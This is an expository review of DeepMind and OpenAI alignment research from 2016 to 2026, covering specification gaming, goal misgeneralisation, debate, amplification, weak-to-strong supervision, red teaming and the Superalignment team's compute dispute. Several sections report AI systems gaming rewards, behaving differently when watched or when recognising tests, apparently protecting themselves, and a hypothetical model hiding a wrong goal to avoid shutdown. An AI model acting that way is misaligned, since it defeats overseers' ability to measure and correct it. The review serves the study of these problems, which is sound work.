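One example is a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, so it flipped the block over instead. Another example comes from CoastRunners, the video game on which the gridworld race was based. Clark and Amodei reported in 2016 that an agent playing the game went round in circles hitting the same targets and never finished the course.

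Krakovna and colleagues argued that such behaviour is a fault in the task description, not in the learning algorithm. From an engineer's point of view, the algorithm has done well because it found a clever way to score. A better algorithm can find more intricate loopholes, so mistakes in the description matter more as AI improves. They gave the example of a future traffic system rewarded for satisfying its users, which could nudge people towards destinations that are easier to reach instead of giving them good directions.

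The list gathered scattered anecdotes and gave them a name that researchers outside DeepMind still applied to language models in 2026. At least one of those researchers kept a similar list.

### Did the toy worlds tell anyone about language models?

A common criticism of this early work is that it transferred poorly to language models. A gridworld agent starts with no knowledge and learns from a million steps of trial and error, whereas a language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people want. A user can also tell a language model the task, so the remedy for Sarsa is of little help to someone training a chatbot. The gridworld researchers had warned that such simple worlds leave out every problem that comes from complexity. Tracr, a later DeepMind tool for building networks whose workings are known in advance, had a similar problem. Shah and colleagues reported in their 2024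 review that it was used less than they had hoped because its networks differ so much from normally trained ones.

Defenders reply that the concepts transferred even though the algorithms did not. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, tested this by giving four language models the gridworlds as text. In the boat race, GPT-5-mini fell into the same back-and-forth loop as the agents of 2017. Its reasoning described the oscillation, but the model continued. In the supervisor world, all four models took the hazardous short cut whether or not the supervisor was present. When Çağatan and Zhao trained smaller models directly on the visible reward, the gap between visible and hidden scores widened.

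Several details complicate these results. The prompts did not state the goal. When Çağatan and Zhao told one model to complete laps, its average hidden score in the boat race rose from −9 to 22, although a different model reached 48 without that instruction. GPT-5-mini averaged only 9 points of visible reward in that race, against 24 for the model that drove round properly, so its looping seems at least partly due to confusion. The model that drove round properly also scored very well on the hidden measure in the off-switch world, but only because it misidentified the interruption square as an item to pick up.

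The defenders have better evidence in recent work on DeepMind's own models. Shah and Farquhar reported that Gemini sometimes behaves worse when it recognises a test, apparently because it treats the test as a measure of strategic skill. This is a reversed form of the absent-supervisor problem, in which an agent acts differently depending on whether people are watching. They also traced a case in which a model seemed to protect itself to ambiguous instructions. Researchers were already asking these questions in 2016 and 2017, but they now answer them by investigating a trained model instead of proving theorems about its learning rule.

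*AI Safety Gridworlds* acknowledged that most of these questions were already in the literature. DeepMind's contribution was to put them in a form that machine-learning researchers could test.

### Learning the reward, and then getting help to judge it

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) sets out a research agenda based on the hope that a model could learn the hidden score from people, which would eliminate the specification problem. The agenda extends the 2017 preferences method to much harder tasks.

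The agenda assumes that a model can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that judging a result is often easier than producing it. The second assumption has a parallel in computer science, where finding a round trip that visits every point of a network exactly once can take a very long time, but checking a proposed trip is quick.

Leike and colleagues proposed recursive reward modelling for tasks whose results are too hard for a person to judge alone. They imagined training an AI to write a fantasy novel. Reading every attempt in full would take the user far too long, so the user first trains assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and describe how the characters develop. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, and a person can teach it with ordinary feedback. The user then relies on the assistants' reports to judge the novelist, and the finished system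 can help people judge something harder still. Leike and colleagues compared this to a company in which each manager assesses only their own staff.

They listed five obstacles:

- People may not be able to supply enough feedback.
- The reward model may fail in situations unlike those it learned from.
- The agent may hack the reward.
- Some outcomes are too harmful to allow even once during training.
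- The agent may learn the wrong behaviour even from a correct reward.

Leike and colleagues thought reward hacking might be the method's greatest weakness. In one Atari experiment, researchers had stopped updating a reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's scores rose while the real game score collapsed, much as in the experiments that Gao and colleagues ran four years later. Leike and colleagues also did not know whether an assistant's small errors would grow at each level or die out. They presented their agenda as a set of research questions and set aside the question of whose preferences an AI should follow.

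Leike later moved to OpenAI and helped lead the work on InstructGPT, which used the simple version of reward modelling in a product. OpenAI pursued the recursive part in its research on assisted judgement.

DeepMind continued to pursue this aim under the name "amplified oversight", one of the group's three big bets in 2023 and 2024. The work mostly focused on debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a judge. The first results were discouraging. Shah and colleagues reported in 2024 that weak AI judges did no better with debates than without them when the debaters had no more information than the judge. They suspected that the models were bad at judging. By July 2026 the oversight researchers were putting most of their effort into debate experiments that they had not yet published, so outsiders cannot tell whether debate has started to work.

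### The right reward and the wrong goal

The last obstacle on Leike's list became a research subject of its own, and academic researchers were the first to demonstrate it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), by Langosco of Cambridge, Koch and four others, including DeepMind's Orseau, used CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts on the left and dodges obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers moved it, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles with skill, because it had learned to go right. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

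Langosco and colleagues first called this "objective robustness failure", then adopted the name "goal misgeneralisation" from Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), the DeepMind paper, extended the idea beyond reinforcement learning. Under its definition, a system misgeneralises its goal if it could do the intended task in a new setting but competently does something else.

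Unlike the Lego robot, which could earn its reward by flipping a block, the agent in Shah and colleagues' clearest case had a correct reward. In a simulated 3D world, it earned points for visiting coloured spheres in the right order and lost points for mistakes. During training it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow. The researchers then swapped in a partner that always went the wrong way. The agent followed this partner too, steering round obstacles while its score fell, although it could see the score. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, an ordinary failure of skill that is usually less harmful than competently pursuing the wrong goal.

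The same thing happened with language, without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues showed Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of sums with two unknown quantities. In each example, the computer asked for the missing values before answering. When Gopher was given 6 + 2, where nothing was missing, it still asked, "What's 6?"

The paper's serious concern is a far more capable system that has learned the wrong goal and knows that people will shut it down if it misbehaves. Such a system would behave perfectly in training and score the same as one that had learned the intended goal, so improving the reward would not distinguish the two.

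More varied training can fix the known cases, including CoinRun, but designers have to think of the right variety in advance. Shah and colleagues imagined an assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurant tables for its user's meetings. Its designers would not have thought to include a pandemic in the training.

The evidence has two weaknesses. The researchers had built many of their examples to show the effect, and they acknowledged that these give little evidence of how often it occurs. Outside a laboratory, it can also be hard to tell whether a model learned the wrong goal or was trained on the wrong reward. InstructGPT, for example, once gave detailed advice on robbing a grocery store. This might be goal misgeneralisation, if the model had learned from harmless questions to be informative and then answered harmful ones the same way. But OpenAI had told its labellers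 to put helpfulness first, so their feedback may have favoured such answers. One of InstructGPT's creators guessed that the labellers had disagreed.

The concept still spread quickly. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that making a system better at planning can make matters worse if it is planning towards the wrong goal. *CoinRun* (2023), named after the game, describes an agent that continued to learn, without further reward, in levels with relocated coins and went for the coin. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the distinction between wrong rewards and wrongly learned goals to organise its account of how AI could go astray. The idea changed the DeepMind group's plans. Shah and colleagues wrote in 2024 that even perfect oversight during training would not clearly be enough, and that they would also need measures such as adversarial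 training and monitoring.

### Rewarding the steps or the answer

Trainers can reward a language model that writes out its reasoning either for a correct final answer or for each correct step. Rewarding only the answer takes less human labelling, but the model may reach it by bad reasoning, which could in time include methods that people would reject if they understood them. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison of the two approaches, using a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a standard set of school mathematics problems.

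The researchers counted wrong final answers and trace errors, their term for solutions that reached the right answer with at least one wrong step. Trace errors worried them more because checking the final answer does not catch them. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers chose one either by taking the most common answer or by scoring the solutions with a reward model.

| Training | Choice of solution | Wrong answer | Right answer, faulty step |
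|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Imitating human solutions | Reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on an answer-based reward model | Reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning on a step-based reward model | Reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

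Training on answers alone produced nearly as many correct answers as training on human solutions, but much worse reasoning. Surprisingly, the reward models in the last two rows worked about equally well, though one had learned only from whether final answers were right and the other from people's judgements of individual steps. The answer-based model's predictions agreed more closely with people's judgements of the steps than with the answer labels it had trained on. Uesato and colleagues cautioned that this might be specific to their dataset, because recognising sound steps may be the easiest way to predict a right answer in school arithmetic.

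Their trace errors are also imprecise. The 3.4% figure could be anywhere from 0 to 6.8%, depending on whether one rater or both had to object to a step. The table is stronger evidence for the large gap between 12.4% and 4.4% than for any ranking of the last two rows, though the raters' ranges overlap even across that gap.

OpenAI soon studied step-by-step supervision on harder mathematics. DeepMind later developed a related method called MONA, in which an overseer approves an agent's individual actions based on how promising they look, and the agent gets no credit for the eventual outcome. According to Shah and Farquhar, this removes the incentive to cheat over several steps, even in ways the overseer could not have spotted. The group has also shifted its interest from rewarding models' written reasoning to reading it. The 2026 review lists among the group's main achievements that it helped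 persuade the industry that a model's reasoning is worth keeping legible so that people can monitor it.

### One language model attacking another

Red teaming by hand is slow because people have to think of each attack. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) used a second model to generate the attacks. The attacking model writes questions, the target answers them, and a classifier trained to recognise harmful text scores the answers. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train attackers to ask questions that drew bad answers, with the classifier's score as the reward and a drift penalty like the one used in RLHF. They applied the approach to dialogue, and also looked for leaked training data and contact details. The method finds only the harms that the classifier can recognise.

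Ethan Perez, who led the project, was soon working with Anthropic. He co-authored *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), in which Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues released 38,961 attacks for others to study. They found that models trained with RLHF became harder to attack as they grew, while three other types showed no such trend. By 2024 the Google DeepMind team responsible for Gemini's safety was doing a lot of automated red teaming. In 2026 the alignment group described Gram, a system that automatically audits models for a tendency to sabotage and then looks for the cause. Automated red teaming clearly went from a research idea to routine practice, though other companies had strong reasons of their own to automate such tests.

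### Testing for dangerous abilities

*Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks* (2023), by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, focused on what a model is able to do, whereas red teaming looks for bad behaviour. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something that might cause severe harm, such as breaking into a computer network. A model that cannot break in poses little danger of that kind, whatever its goals or its user's intentions. If it can, the test does not show whether it would, and the company has to rely on safeguards.

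In their 2024 review, Shah and colleagues credited the paper with setting out the basic principles of such tests. The group then built a suite of them and ran it on Gemini 1.0, Gemini 1.5 and the openly available Gemma 2. They considered the Gemini 1.5 results sufficient to rule out extreme risk with high confidence. They also contributed test environments to OpenAI's public suite, and believed that their own suite had influenced how tests were designed elsewhere. Of the eight works, this proposal influenced company policy most directly, through Google's Frontier Safety Framework of 2024, which ties levels of dangerous capability to protective measures. Critics noted that the framework contained no commitments. Shah and colleagues agreed, but argued that the science was too immature for commitments and that what mattered was whether the company did the work.

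Two years later the tests had become too much for the safety group alone, and many teams across Google shared the work. Shah and Farquhar believed that the framework had led the company to start on safeguards well before it needed them. Their main example was probes, small detectors that monitor a model's internal activity and help catch misuse. Probes affect many parts of Google's systems and take a long time to install, so it was valuable to start early. This is the team's own account, and it describes added protections rather than a delayed or cancelled release.

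The group also tried to organise its research into a plan. In 2024, Shah and colleagues conceded that their main projects did not necessarily amount to a systematic way of addressing risk. The result was *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), which the 2026 review recommends as the best statement of the group's overall vision and describes as very useful for organising its work.

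Testing what a model is inclined to do has proved harder than testing what it can do. Shah and Farquhar wrote that projects to test inclinations are usually either important or tractable, but not both. Their group now tests whether models commit sabotage when they have the chance, using realistic situations drawn from actual use. They expect this to catch early, clumsy schemers but probably not very competent ones.

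## OpenAI's research on supervising models that outperform their supervisors

RLHF works only while people can tell a good answer from a bad one. If a model writes a million lines of complicated code, the person rating it can't tell whether the code follows the instructions or is safe to run, and the reward model learns from the rater's guesses. In 2016, researchers worried mostly that checking a model's work took too long. From 2018, OpenAI's safety researchers worked on a harder problem, how to oversee a model that knows more than the person checking it. That year, OpenAI published two proposals, debate and iterated amplification, and DeepMind proposed training assistants to help the person judge.

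### Debate

In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and training rewards the one the judge picks. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method, which rests on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". The paper gives the example of choosing a holiday. One debater suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The first points out that the user's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that the express service takes only two weeks. The judge may have known none of this but can follow each point once a debater raises it. The debate stays short because it follows only one line of argument about the two places.

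Irving and colleagues supported the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they need. A judge working alone can settle only questions that are quick to answer. If someone proposes an answer, the judge can also settle questions whose answers are quick to check. A second debater who attacks the answer lets the judge settle still more questions, and each further turn adds to them. With enough turns, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes.

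Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 78,498 primes below a million. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims there are 78,499. She then has to say how many are in each half of the range, and since her total is wrong, at least one of those counts must be wrong too. Her opponent, Bob, picks a half with a wrong count, and Alice has to split it again. After about 20 splits they are arguing about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge does some addition and tests one number instead of a million.

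The proof assumes perfect debaters, and perfect play could take far more computing power than anyone has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) later described debates that the honest side can win with limited computing power. Neither result shows how well people judge debates.

The 2018 experiment used no people. The judge was a small image classifier trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few randomly chosen pixels. On its own, it was right 59.4% of the time with six pixels and 48.2% with four. In the debate, two players who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest player won 88.9% of the time with six pixels and 85.2% with four. This was a demanding test because the dishonest player could try all nine wrong digits and needed only one to succeed. However, it had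 to name a digit before the first pixel was revealed. When it could change its answer during the game, the honest player's success rate with four pixels fell to 59.7%. The players also couldn't lie about the pixels themselves, whereas a debater using language can invent facts.

Irving and colleagues informally tested a version with people, in which the judge had to decide whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and they found it very hard to lie. They worried more about judges who already hold false beliefs, and about conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence, since a debater can win by refuting a single point. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) examined the theory and noted that few problems are naturally contests between two sides. Debate research later continued at DeepMind, where it was still experimental in 2026.

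### Amplification, and a test on novels

In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard question into easier ones, copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. This makes it a slightly better assistant, so the person can use it to tackle slightly harder questions, and the cycle repeats. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of a city comparing two designs for a transit system. Copies of the model could estimate building costs, delays and the effects on different groups of passengers, while a person decided how much each should count.

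They tested the method on five mathematical puzzles. In one, the model received a rule that rearranges the numbers from 1 to 64 and had to work out where a number ends up after up to 63 applications of the rule. To find where 5 lands after 40 applications, one can ask the model where it lands after 20, then ask where that number lands after 20 more. The untrained model answers at random. But two or three applications are easy to work out without its help, so it learns those first. It can then help with four to seven, then with eight to fifteen, and so on.

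The model learned all five puzzles almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers, though it used about twice the computation per question. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the puzzle, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. However, a hand-written program split the questions, so Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the experiment did not show whether people can split up real tasks.

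In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) tried a related method with human judges. They cut novels into passages and trained GPT-3 to summarise each passage, then groups of those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. Labellers compared each summary only with the passage or summaries it condensed, so they never had to read the whole novel. Each judgement on a whole book would have cost more than 50 times as much.

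For the final test, two labellers read each of the 40 most popular books of 2020, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. They gave a score of 6 out of 7 to just over 5% of the best model's summaries, and a 5 to just over 15%. The summaries were much worse than human ones on average, and often read like lists of events. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the heroine's hand for a dance. The model, which had seen only that passage, reported a marriage proposal.

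DeepMind's 2018 agenda had left open whether an assistant's small mistakes would grow from one level to the next. In the book-summarization work by Wu and colleagues, they did. Summaries of whole books scored lower than summaries at any level below, and the last large model trained on all the levels was noticeably worse than the one before it. Amplification seems to have stalled as a training method after this. The GPT-3 models could process only about 1,500 words at a time, so people had to split books up. Later models could process a whole novel at once, but the person judging the summary still hasn't read the book.

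### Models that point out flaws

A simpler way to help the judge is to train a model to write critiques. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained one on human-written critiques of short summaries. In one of their examples, a summary sets a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique points out that the kingdom is in a video game.

They then asked labellers to find as many flaws as they could in a summary, with or without eight critiques from the model. Labellers with the critiques found about 50% more flaws. The increase could have come from labellers accepting bad critiques, so the researchers also had people write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden mistake. Labellers found that mistake 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers of these summaries judged about the same share of the labellers' criticisms valid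 in both cases, 71% and 73%.

With help, labellers found more flaws but still missed more than half of the planted mistakes. Most of the extra flaws were minor, usually something the summary had left out.

A second finding, which matters more for safety, is that models were better at telling that an answer was flawed than at explaining the flaw to a person. The researchers found no clear sign that this gap was smaller in larger models. A model may therefore contain information about its own mistakes that its critiques leave out. Larger models were, however, better at criticising their own summaries, even though those summaries had fewer obvious faults.

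Critiques came closer to everyday use than debate or amplification did. In June 2024 OpenAI announced CriticGPT, which points out bugs in ChatGPT's code to the people who rate it, and said it was starting to bring such models into its labelling work.

### Marking each step

In 2022, DeepMind found that rewarding a model's individual steps in school arithmetic produced about as many right answers as rewarding only the result. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) repeated the comparison with a stronger model, harder mathematics and far more human labels. Labellers marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. A reward model learned from these marks to estimate the chance that each step is right, and a solution's score is the product of those chances. One bad step therefore gives the whole solution a low score. Ten steps at 98% each give a score of 0.82, but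 if one of them drops to 20%, the score falls to 0.17.

The researchers had a version of GPT-4 write many solutions to each problem and kept the one that the step-based reward model scored highest. This method solved 78.2% of a sample of 500 problems from MATH, a standard set of hard school problems. They also tested it on 234 questions from recent exams, which the model couldn't have seen in training. It solved 72.9% of them, compared with 63.8% when using a reward model trained only on final answers and 61.3% when taking the most common answer.

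The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so this comparison did not isolate the effect of marking steps. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller comparison with identical solutions, using their large reward model in place of human labellers, and marking steps still gave better results. They suggested that DeepMind had seen little difference because it compared a small amount of step marking with a large amount of feedback on final answers. In their own data, that comparison also gave about equal results.

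They called this a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method also worked better, so companies would have a commercial reason to adopt it. But the experiment measured only whether answers were correct. The researchers argued that the method is safer because it rewards reasoning that people have approved, but they did not test this. Their labellers could also see the correct final answer, which nobody will have when a model works on a problem that people can't solve.

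Other researchers have adopted step-by-step supervision more widely than anything else in this line of work, though they have largely replaced the human labellers. One common method, described in *LeanPRM* (2026), is to have a model finish a solution many times from a given step and count how often it gets the right answer. *LeanPRM* takes its own labels from Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that any learned judge of steps can be gamed, as other reward models can, and uses fixed automatic checks instead. Such checks suit mathematics and code, but the original problem was how to supervise work that can't be checked automatically.

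### A weak model in the teacher's place

Nobody in 2023 could test how well people supervise a superhuman model, because none existed. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues used a small model in place of the human supervisor. They trained it on a task, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels, mistakes included. They wanted to know whether the larger model would copy the mistakes or use what it had already learned to outperform the small model.

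To measure this they also trained the large model on correct labels, which gave a ceiling, and then calculated the performance gap recovered:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Suppose the small model gets 60% of questions right and the large one gets 90% when it learns from correct labels. If the large model gets 75% after learning from the small one, it has recovered 15 of the 30 points between them, or half the gap. If it gets only 60%, it has recovered none of the gap.

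On 22 standard language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its teacher was roughly as capable as GPT-2. This rose to nearly 80% when the researchers also rewarded the student for confident answers of its own, even where these contradicted the teacher. In the invented example, the student would now score 84%. On chess puzzles, the smallest teachers were almost useless, but training a chain of models, each a little larger than its teacher, improved the results.

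The worst results came from the task that matters most for RLHF, predicting which of two chatbot answers people prefer. The student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap on this task, a score of 63% in the example. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

They also explained why even the good results might overstate how well the method would work on superhuman models. GPT-4's training data already included examples of people doing these tasks well, whereas nobody has written down examples of superhuman work. And a small model's mistakes may be hard to imitate, while a superhuman model could probably predict what a person would say very well, including the person's mistakes. Later work has mostly refined the idea. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical study with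 some experiments, found that the student's success depends heavily on how accurate the teacher is and how well the teacher's confidence matches its accuracy. It also warned against training the student for too long, because the student then starts to learn the teacher's errors.

### Looking inside the model

All these methods evaluate a model by its output. Chris Olah's group at OpenAI tried to understand how a network produces that output, and from March 2020 it published its results in a series of articles called Circuits. The group studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. It argued that many of the network's units, or neurons, detect something recognisable, such as a curve at a particular angle, and that people can read the connections between neurons as small pieces of a program. For example, one neuron that detects cars combines signals from others that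 detect windows, car bodies and wheels, and responds most strongly when the windows are above the wheels. Members of the group later made some curve detectors by setting the connections by hand, and these detectors behaved much like the ones the network had learned.

They also found neurons with no single clear meaning, including one that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. If a network packs several unrelated features into the same neurons, it can't be understood by reading one neuron at a time.

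Later interpretability research used the same method and had the same problem. After Olah left for Anthropic, his group there looked for circuits in language models, and from 2023 it used sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate the mixed signals into cleaner features. In 2023 OpenAI researchers tried to automate interpretation by having GPT-4 write an explanation for every neuron in a version of GPT-2, but only about 1,000 of some 300,000 explanations scored well. Researchers still disagreed about the approach in 2025, when DeepMind's interpretability team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders after simpler probes did better at detecting harmful requests.

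### The Superalignment team and its computing power

On July 5, 2023, OpenAI brought much of this work together in a team led by Sutskever and Leike. OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of solving the core technical problems of controlling superintelligent AI within four years. The team planned to build an automated researcher about as good as a human one and have it do much of the work. It would use AI to help judge AI, search automatically for problems in a model's behaviour and internals, and deliberately train misaligned models to see whether its tests caught them. Most of the old alignment team joined, according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023).

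OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". This meant a fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the company's total as it secured more. If that total doubled every year, the whole amount promised would equal 2.5% of it by July 2026. OpenAI didn't say how much it would provide in any given year.

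The team never got close to the promised 20% of OpenAI's computing power, according to half a dozen people who spoke to Kahn (2024) for *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*. They said the team received far less through the ordinary quarterly budget, and executives routinely refused its requests for more between budgets. One of them said nobody had told the team how to count the 20%, which could have meant 5% a year for four years, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Tech Brew, summarising the *New Yorker* investigation of 2026, gives the team's actual share as about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

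Kahn's sources were anonymous, and some may have been team members with a grievance. But Leike said publicly that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. The sources disagreed mainly about when the shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with other board members to dismiss Altman, who soon returned as chief executive. Another said it had existed from the start.

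Sutskever and Leike resigned within hours of each other in May 2024 (Hetzner, 2024, *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*). Sutskever said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. Leike wrote a few days later that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then disbanded the team of about 25 people and moved its members to other research groups. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thanked Leike and promised rigorous testing, with more emphasis on models then in development than on theories about future ones. There is a reasonable case for dispersing the team, since safety researchers who work alongside other staff may have more effect on what the company builds. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this case seriously but thought critics had good reason for doubt.

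OpenAI's public pledge did not give the safety team real resources. The pledge had no schedule and no agreed measure, and the executives who allocated computing power could refuse the team's requests. Kahn's sources said that Sutskever was the only person on the team with enough standing to argue for its share. On the loosest reading of the pledge, OpenAI could still have kept it by providing most of the computing power in the fourth year, but it disbanded the team after ten months.

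Because the pledge was public, staff and reporters had a figure to hold the company to, but it did not stop researchers from leaving. By August 2024, according to Fortune, Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu had left. Sutskever and Leike had also gone, as had Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking information. At least six of the twelve people who wrote the weak-to-strong paper were therefore gone within nine months of its publication.

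## How the companies' alignment research compares with academic and independent work

DeepMind and OpenAI published a small share of the AI safety research that appeared between 2016 and 2023. Universities published far more papers, but the companies' papers received more citations on average. Estimates of the total differ more than eightyfold, mostly because people disagree about what counts as safety research.

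### Counting papers

The broadest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks research. *The state of global AI safety research* (ETO, 2024) counts about 30,000 AI safety articles from 2017 to 2022, only 2% of AI research, with Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford among the largest producers. ETO's *AI safety*, which covers 2019 to 2024, ranks Carnegie Mellon first with 646 articles. ETO's *How we define AI safety* explains that ETO had to write a definition because the field has no dedicated journal or standard category. The count includes work on fairness, gender bias and data poisoning (corrupting the examples a model learns from), which the alignment teams at DeepMind and OpenAI seldom studied.

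An earlier Georgetown study, CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, covered only robustness, interpretability and learning rewards from people. Some of its search terms came from DeepMind's description of robustness research, so DeepMind had some influence on what the study counted.

*TAI safety bibliographic database* (Riedel and Deibel, 2020) used a much stricter rule. It included a paper only if the work was motivated by concern about transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly, and would probably not have been written otherwise. This gave about 360 items from 2016 to 2020, all from 17 organisations with a declared interest in safety. DeepMind and OpenAI, which account for very few of the articles in the count of 30,000, were among the four largest contributors of technical papers here, along with Oxford's Future of Humanity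 Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley.

Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley researcher, objected in the comments that the rule favoured organisations known for safety. The database included AugMix, a method with DeepMind co-authors for making image classifiers cope with altered pictures. It left out a test of the same ability by the same first author in the same year. The test had no DeepMind co-authors and four times as many citations, and would have been the database's most cited paper of 2019 by a wide margin. Riedel replied that he found papers mainly by asking safety organisations for lists, and that he would now drop most of DeepMind's robustness papers too. Steinhardt had a good point, because a robustness paper could count as safety research if it came from DeepMind and as ordinary machine learning if it came from Carnegie Mellon.

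A third approach is to look only at the main machine-learning conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* (2026) used a language model to classify every paper accepted at three of them by its title and abstract. It found 215 safety papers out of 22,661 from 2019 to 2023, or about 1%. This count leaves out preprints, reports and blog posts, where much alignment work first appeared.

### Counting citations

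The companies compare better on citations than on number of papers. When ETO counted only the most-cited tenth of each year's articles, Google moved to the top, followed by Stanford and MIT. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared five companies with six American universities from January 2020 to March 2025. The universities had 795 papers on safety and reliability and the companies had 383, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic each had far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. Across all research on generative AI, the companies averaged about 78 citations per paper and the universities about 22.

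These figures cover whole companies, not just their safety teams, and run past 2023. Citations also measure popularity, since people who train chatbots cite RLHF papers whether or not they care about safety. Riedel and Deibel warned that citations measure at best how much people discuss a paper, and compared relying on them to judging importance by what people discuss most on Twitter.

Every year from 2016 to 2021, a reviewer with a background in investment read safety organisations' papers, instead of counting them, and compared the work with what each organisation had spent, to help donors choose between them. In the last review, the reviewer concluded that companies were doing a growing share of the best work, but discussed twelve pieces led by CHAI, which spent about $1.25 million that year, and only three each from OpenAI and DeepMind. One of the three from each company was mainly about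 making models more capable. The reviewer also disclosed many conflicts of interest without naming them, so these judgements should be treated with some caution.

### What each side worked on

Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, looked at subjects as well as totals. They collected 707 preprints and 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers share ideas quickly. Software converted the title and opening of each text into numbers, with similar numbers for similar subjects, and used these to sort the texts into five groups. The researchers looked at who had written the most in each group and then named it.

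Theoretical work tended to appear on the forum and applied work in preprints. In the group on the foundations of alignment, the four most prolific named authors were Stuart Armstrong at Oxford, Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and John Wentworth, an independent researcher. None of them worked for DeepMind or OpenAI. Four Berkeley professors were the most prolific in the group on agents trained by reinforcement learning. Even in the group that covered language models, Steinhardt and his Berkeley colleague Dan Hendrycks came first, ahead of Christiano and DeepMind's Pushmeet Kohli.

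This method favours people who write many short pieces, so the data are better evidence of what people worked on than of who achieved most. Armstrong had 154 items in the foundations group alone, and a forum post counted the same as a paper that took a large team a year. Kirchner and colleagues also acknowledged that the choice of five groups was partly subjective.

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, examined the companies' side more closely. They found 80 relevant papers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic between January 2022 and July 2024, and put each in the category that fitted best:

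| Subject | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving human feedback | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Systems that are safe by design | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Deliberately misaligned models, built for study | 1 |
| Risks from several AIs interacting | 0 |
| Controlling AIs that may be misaligned | 0 |

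Delaney and colleagues also considered why a company would fund each kind of research. The research might improve the company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful. Companies have good reasons to fund work on human feedback, since better feedback can make a chatbot less offensive and more helpful. Delaney and colleagues expected weaker incentives for work on deliberately misaligned models, interacting AIs and safe design, and thought these subjects might progress slowly without outside money or effort.

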